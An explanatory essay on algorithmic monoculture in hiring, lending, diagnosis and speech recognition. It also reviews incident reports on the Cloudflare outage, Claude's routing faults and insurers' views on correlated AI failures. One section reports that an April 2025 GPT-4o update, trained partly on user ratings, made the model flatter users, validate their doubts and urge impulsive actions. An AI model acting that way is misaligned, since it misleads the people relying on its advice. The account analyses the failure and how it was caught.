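In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) focus on applicants instead of employers. They imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They argue that this arbitrary rule does not normally wrong the people it excludes, because applicants have no general right to a decision that serves the employer's interests. But if one algorithm replaces a thousand managers, its quirks can shut the same person out of much of the job market. They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. An algorithm can exclude individuals this way even if it meets every common standard of fairness between groups.

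In the abstract for a talk listed as MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel adds that human mistakes typically vary, while a person who is assessed by the same model again may be wrongly rejected again. But human errors can also coincide. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

#### A fixed number of jobs

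The main reply to Creel and Hellman is that someone has to go without a job if there are more candidates than jobs. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which many firms fill a fixed number of places. Each applicant has a true value, and firms see that value plus random noise. All firms see the same noisy score under monoculture, while each sees its own under polyculture. Every firm makes offers to applicants whose scores are above a cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best.

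Independent scores give applicants more chances to do well, but the cutoff rises to compensate. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 500 jobs at 25 firms. If all the firms use one shared score, each accepts the top 50%. If each firm scores applicants independently, each accepts only its top 2.7%. Half the applicants then clear at least one firm's cutoff, so 500 people are left without a job in both cases.

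Monoculture changes which applicants are hired. Peng and Garg prove that if the noise in scores rarely takes extreme values, a large number of firms scoring applicants independently will together hire almost exactly the best ones, even though each firm's scores are unreliable. This is because a strong applicant will nearly always score well with at least one firm. Under monoculture, firms share the same score, so a strong applicant with one unlucky score gets no offers, however many firms there are.

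Applicants who find work under monoculture get jobs they like better, and extra applications help less, as in the simulated job market described earlier. In this model, extra applications don't help at all under monoculture, whereas under polyculture they favour people who have the means to submit many. Peng and Garg mention that American college applicants who applied to at least 15 colleges were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

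Hedden and Raghavan reject the exclusion objection altogether because the number of jobs is fixed. They give a case with three candidates and two firms that rank them at random. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate is last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. The risk is one third in both cases. With independent rankings, people can miss out even if no algorithm rates them badly. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second may lose each job to a different rival.

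They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. If every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, using only one would guarantee that a group was excluded, while using several might not. If no algorithm had such a bias, a shared ranking would never exclude an entire group, but a combination of different rankings still could. This argument covers only the exclusion of everyone in a group, not the more common problem at pymetrics, where the models recommended some Black applicants for each job but too few.

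#### Getting past the first screen

Hedden and Raghavan disagree with their opponents partly about which stage of hiring matters. Creel focuses on résumé screening and argues that an applicant screened out by every algorithm never had a chance, because no person considered the application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs had no chance of winning the championship when the season began. In their view, getting past the screen is worth little to someone who does not get the job.

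The number of people who pass a screen doesn't have to be fixed, though. pymetrics recommended everyone who scored at least 0.5, so more varied models could have given more people at least one recommendation without taking one from anyone else. The extra recommendations would not have created jobs, but they would have changed whom recruiters could choose from. Employers and applicants both benefit when a strong candidate gets a second look, so Peng and Garg's result is a reason to care about screening even if only the final job counts.

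Creel also argues that people excluded by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion. One version of this idea is that everyone with some claim to a job deserves some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that spreading chances more evenly can make them less fair. Suppose the fair chances of getting a job are 90% for a strong candidate and 10% for a weaker one. Always giving the strong candidate the job is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

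#### Exclusion over time

For a given number of people without jobs, it is worse if they are always the same people. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could keep the same people out of work, but they note that a good algorithm will respond when someone gains experience or a qualification. They also show that varied algorithms can exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job.

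The pymetrics records give some reason to doubt that real systems respond quickly. Pymetrics scored the same game results for 330 days, so an applicant could not improve them during most of a year-long search. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite research linking long unemployment to worse health and fewer interviews, which would make repeated exclusion more harmful than the same number of rejections spread across more people. They did not measure how long any applicant stayed unemployed. Comparing job searches before and after employers changed vendors would provide much better evidence than either the models or the existing records.

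### What diverse algorithms know

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms can carry more information than one. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the firms' estimates of those values had a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms with independent estimates hired better candidates than firms that shared a single estimate.

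Diverse algorithms can also help people learn. Suppose doctors must choose between two treatments and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment does badly at first by chance and all the doctors share their records, they may all abandon it and never discover the mistake. If they work in separate groups that do not share records, at least one group is more likely to keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than one group with shared records to produce enough evidence to identify the better option. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. The objection is weaker if a system deliberately tries uncertain options, as many online platforms do, or if some users ignore its advice.

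The advantage of using different algorithms depends on how independent their errors are. Peng and Garg's model assumes that firms' errors are independent, but Kim and colleagues found strongly correlated errors among language models that rated the same résumés. Buying from several vendors may therefore provide only part of the benefit.

### Services without a fixed number of places

The argument from a fixed number of jobs fails for medical diagnosis and speech recognition, because one person getting a correct result does not stop another from getting one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a similar limit in film awards. If every jury used the same ranking, one actor could win every prize, so monoculture would leave more actors with nothing. They leave medicine to future work.

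They treat lending as similar to hiring, since lenders have a limited amount of money. The comparison is only roughly true, because a bank that approves everyone above a fixed credit score can lend more when more people qualify. An error shared by all the credit models could therefore reduce the total number of loans.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument does not carry over directly either, because it depends on a person hired by one firm being unavailable to the next. A trade-off between accuracy and independence remains. Suppose three companies could either share one speech recogniser with a 10% error rate or each use a different one with a 20% error rate and independent failures. Independence would help callers who can switch between the three far more than the extra accuracy would, because they would have no working product only 0.8% of the time, compared with 10% under the shared recogniser.

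Diagnosis is different because patients usually cannot tell which answer is right. If three diagnostic systems have independent 20% error rates and a hospital follows the majority in a yes/no decision, it will be wrong 10.4% of the time, slightly more often than with one shared system that has a 10% error rate. The three systems would still disagree on 48% of cases, which could prompt a doctor to look more closely, whereas copies of one system would never disagree. How much this helps depends on whether the doctor has the time and ability to resolve the disagreements.

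Creel and Hellman's concern applies more directly to these services than to the job market they discuss, because someone whose speech every recogniser gets wrong loses access without anyone else gaining it. The argument about justification also changes. Speech recognition has a right answer, so these failures are errors, and nobody has to decide whether the person deserved the service.

### Randomised decisions and ensembles

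Creel and Hellman recommend making decisions less uniform instead of trying to remove every arbitrary rule, and they propose adding some randomness to the algorithms. For example, employers could send a random 10% of rejected applications to a recruiter. Someone whom a shared model always rejects would then have a 65% chance of at least one human review in ten applications. A typical pymetrics position has about 1,000 rejections, so a recruiter would have about 100 more applications to read.

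This would also show employers how often the model rejects good candidates, which the pymetrics records cannot show. But it would not increase the number of jobs, and if the employer chose whom to hire at random, better candidates could lose jobs to weaker ones. Randomness is therefore easier to defend in deciding whom to consider than whom to hire.

In diagnosis, random answers would add errors, but choosing at random between equally accurate systems would not raise the average error rate. It would also make a patient less likely to get the same wrong answer at every visit. In speech recognition, a company can do better than choosing at random by sending the next attempt to a different recogniser when a call fails.

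An ensemble takes the opposite approach and combines several algorithms into one. Hedden and Raghavan gave all the firms in their simulations the average of the independent estimates, and the firms then hired slightly better candidates than when each firm used its own estimate. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 0.5 to 0.16. If the errors of each pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.37, and adding more estimates could never bring it below 0.35.

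Ensembles may also be impractical. Combining the judgement of every hiring manager would require asking all of them about every applicant, which removes much of the reason to use an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom the shared ranking misses. Companies have less incentive to serve a small dialect group that none of them expects to be profitable.

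Averaging can remove an alternative that a badly served group needs. If nine speech recognisers mistranscribe a dialect and a tenth transcribes it correctly, a majority vote will usually reproduce the error. Callers who can choose the tenth recogniser get a working service, so these users are better served by separate systems that are easy to switch between.

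## Incident reports: faulty updates, shared suppliers and outages

Rival AI services can stop working at the same time if they depend on the same supplier, so switching from one to another may not help. One faulty update can also change the answers that millions of people get from a single service. Most of the public evidence about such events comes from reports that companies publish afterwards.

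People notice an outage sooner than a drop in answer quality, because an outage produces error messages that users see and monitoring software can count. When a service keeps running but gives worse answers, each user sees a reply that looks normal and has nothing to compare it with.

### A network failure that reached rival AI services

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. A failure in its network on 18 November 2025 disrupted X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes (2025), an internet-monitoring service owned by Cisco.

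Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file used by a machine-learning model that estimates how likely each request is to come from a bot. The file normally lists about 60 features of a request. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database it is built from. The query that builds the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate rows, and the list grew to more than 200 features. The software that routes traffic had a limit of 200 and crashed when it read the file.

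Engineers were making the permission change gradually, which normally limits the damage from a mistake. But every five minutes, a database query produced a new file that went to every machine in the network. The file was bad whenever the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, and good otherwise. The gradual change therefore caused intermittent failures across the whole network rather than a constant failure in a small part of it.

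An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customers saw errors. Outside monitoring also detected it within minutes, according to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025). Engineers suspected an attack because the network kept failing and recovering, and by coincidence Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down too. They did not focus on the file until 13:37. Replacing it with an older version restored most traffic by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

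The effect on a website depended on which version of Cloudflare's software handled its traffic. Visitors to sites on the new version got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people. Sites on the old version that ignored the scores were unaffected. Cloudflare did not report the effects by region, but it sent the bad file to machines everywhere.

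As with the call centres that shared one supplier, someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT may have lost access to both, even if the models themselves were running normally.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as those that customers submit, and to add more switches for turning off a faulty feature across the network. Releasing each file to a few machines first would also limit the damage, but it would slow the response to new bots. Cloudflare sends the file everywhere quickly so that it can respond to them sooner.

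### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

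Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which users sometimes give to replies for being agreeable. The same bias could therefore make the model more sycophantic in training and make that change look like an improvement in testing. This is a correlated failure between a system and the test meant to catch its mistakes, and a larger trial of the same kind would not have removed the bias.

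OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, engineers changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got it back first and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

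About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. The company did not say how many of them used the faulty version or how many were harmed. The effect was probably uneven, even though everyone received the same update. Flattery matters less to someone fixing a spreadsheet than to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI's account gives no results by country, language or type of user.

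OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had little reason to suspect that the model's advice had changed. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Faults that reached only some Claude users

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail. The faults were in the systems that run the models, not in the models themselves, and their effects depended on which model, chip and sales platform a customer used.

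The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents, and the replies were worse. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

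The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Suppose that 16% of requests go wrong and everyone sends 20. If each request is routed independently, 97% of users will get at least one bad reply, but almost nobody will get more than ten. If each user always stays on the same server, 16% of users will get 20 bad replies and the rest will get none. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, asking again doesn't help. Sticky routing also explains why some users complained of persistent problems while others saw nothing wrong.

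The other two faults began in late August:

- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips made Claude occasionally choose words that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious mistakes.
- A bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for those chips, sometimes made Claude overlook the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

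Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it releases changes. This should catch a Thai word in an English reply but may miss a wrong Thai word in a Thai reply. The postmortem does not compare the effects on people writing in different languages.

Customers who used Claude through other companies were largely unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and was below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Neither platform had the wrong setting or the compiler bug. The same model bought through another company would have been a good backup during these faults, whereas two different models could become unreachable together in the Cloudflare outage. The number of different models a customer uses is therefore not a reliable measure of how well protected they are.

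#### Why the tests missed the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

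A small routing error is hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 50% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the average score falls by 0.32 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about one point. The test would need about 35,000 questions for the drop to equal two standard errors. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the average would fall by 6.4 points. A test of 1,000 questions would easily reveal that drop, but only if it went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic now plans to run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

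The first public notices gave little idea of how many people had noticed a problem. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes one that referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That is compatible with the later figure of 30% of Claude Code users, because someone who sends hundreds of requests can easily encounter a rare fault. Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), although the fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

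### Time to detection

The table compares the Cloudflare outage with the two changes in behaviour that have the clearest dates.

| | Cloudflare outage | GPT-4o update | Claude routing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users noticed | Mostly error pages | Flattering replies | Worse replies, for some |
| Time until the company recognised a problem | 3 minutes | About 3 days | About 3 weeks |
| Time until the main repair | 3 hours | About 5 days | 30 days |

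Three events cannot establish a general rule, and the size of each fault also matters. The GPT-4o update changed a default that a huge number of people shared, while the routing error initially affected less than 1% of requests. But the order makes sense, because a computer can recognise an error page without knowing what the page should have contained, whereas recognising bad advice requires some idea of what good advice would be.

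A fault that harms only a small language group would be even harder to find. It would barely change an average score, and the group might send too few complaints to stand out. Many of these users might assume that the system had always worked badly in their language.

### What the reports leave uncounted

These accounts cannot show how often updates or suppliers fail, because they describe failures without counting the times nothing went wrong. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, one of which it withdrew. If we count that as one failure in five, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 4% to 62%, and this assumes that nobody overlooked a fault in the other four.

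Cloudflare comes closer to giving a rate. It called the outage its worst since 2019 and said no other in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. But this covers only the largest outages at one company.

Companies are also more likely to explain failures that the public has already noticed. Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail and did so because of the scope and complexity of the faults. A collection of such reports will therefore overrepresent large, visible failures. The companies also investigated themselves. Outsiders could confirm when Cloudflare's customers lost service much more easily than they could check why Claude's answers got worse.

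The three detailed accounts break down harm by model, platform or software version, which is what engineers need to find a fault, but not by country, language or demographic group. An overall figure can hide large differences between places, as it would for the Epic sepsis model, which worked well in some hospitals and badly in others. To find such differences in an incident, a company would have to record users' locations and the languages they were using, then compare each group's error rates before and after the fault began.

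### How insurers assess shared failures

Insurers have a direct interest in the missing rates. As with the bank's phone line, adding customers doesn't remove a risk they share. If 1,000 insured companies all depend on one supplier, the insurer may pay nothing for years and then face 1,000 claims at once.

In November 2026, *AI Resilience* (Zurich Insurance and University of St. Gallen, 2026) announced a joint report on this problem, *The AI resilience challenge*. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report uses "concentration" for reliance on common providers, models or infrastructure. It reserves "correlation" for separate systems that fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision rules, even if they share no provider. Both can produce correlated failures in the broader sense used so far. The Cloudflare outage is an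 example of concentration.

The report sorts risks by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover;
- losses with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once, as the Cloudflare outage did;
- errors that are hard to understand and for which it is unclear who is liable;
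- systemic risks whose scale and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance.

The framework organises risks, but Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that it gives no probabilities of failure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) adds that the study did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The study's evidence comes from 50 interviews. Its example of shared dependence is a faulty update to cybersecurity software that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, which was not an AI failure.

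Zurich also has a commercial interest in the subject, since an insurer may gain if customers worry more about AI. Its executives gave 36 of the 50 interviews. In October 2025, Zurich Insurance (2025) announced an AI laboratory with St. Gallen and ETH Zurich. Karolin Frankenberger, the St. Gallen professor who commented on the new report for the university, is one of the laboratory's sponsors. According to the announcement, the universities will have academic freedom. These ties do not make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to treat the report as informed opinion from within the industry.

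The report's practical advice is easier to judge because it can be tested against the incidents. The report recommends that companies trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers, and check whether they can override AI decisions, switch to an alternative or keep essential work going without AI. A company that listed only its direct suppliers could have counted OpenAI and Anthropic as two independent services and missed that both depended on Cloudflare. But tracing suppliers would not have revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because no supplier had failed and the service was still running. To find that kind of fault, companies need to test the model's answers.

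Insurance claims could eventually provide better evidence. Zurich suggests that similar complaints, claims or lawsuits at unconnected companies might be the first sign of a weakness their systems share. An insurer with many customers is well placed to notice such a pattern, but only for harms that lead to a claim, and people who give up on a speech recogniser rarely file one.

According to Reinsurance News, Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, also warns that reliance on a few cloud and AI providers could make losses build up across many policies at once, but acknowledges that data on past losses are very limited. Zurich's report proposes watching for higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. These signs are ambiguous, because insurers may tighten terms out of uncertainty rather than because failures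 have become more common. They were also not yet widespread. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of excluding it.

Private insurance may not be able to cover the largest shared failures. Zurich's report suggests that governments and insurers might have to share such losses, as they do in some schemes for natural disasters and terrorism. This would also limit what insurers pay. Compensation arrives after the event, so it does not restore service during an outage or correct bad advice before people act on it.
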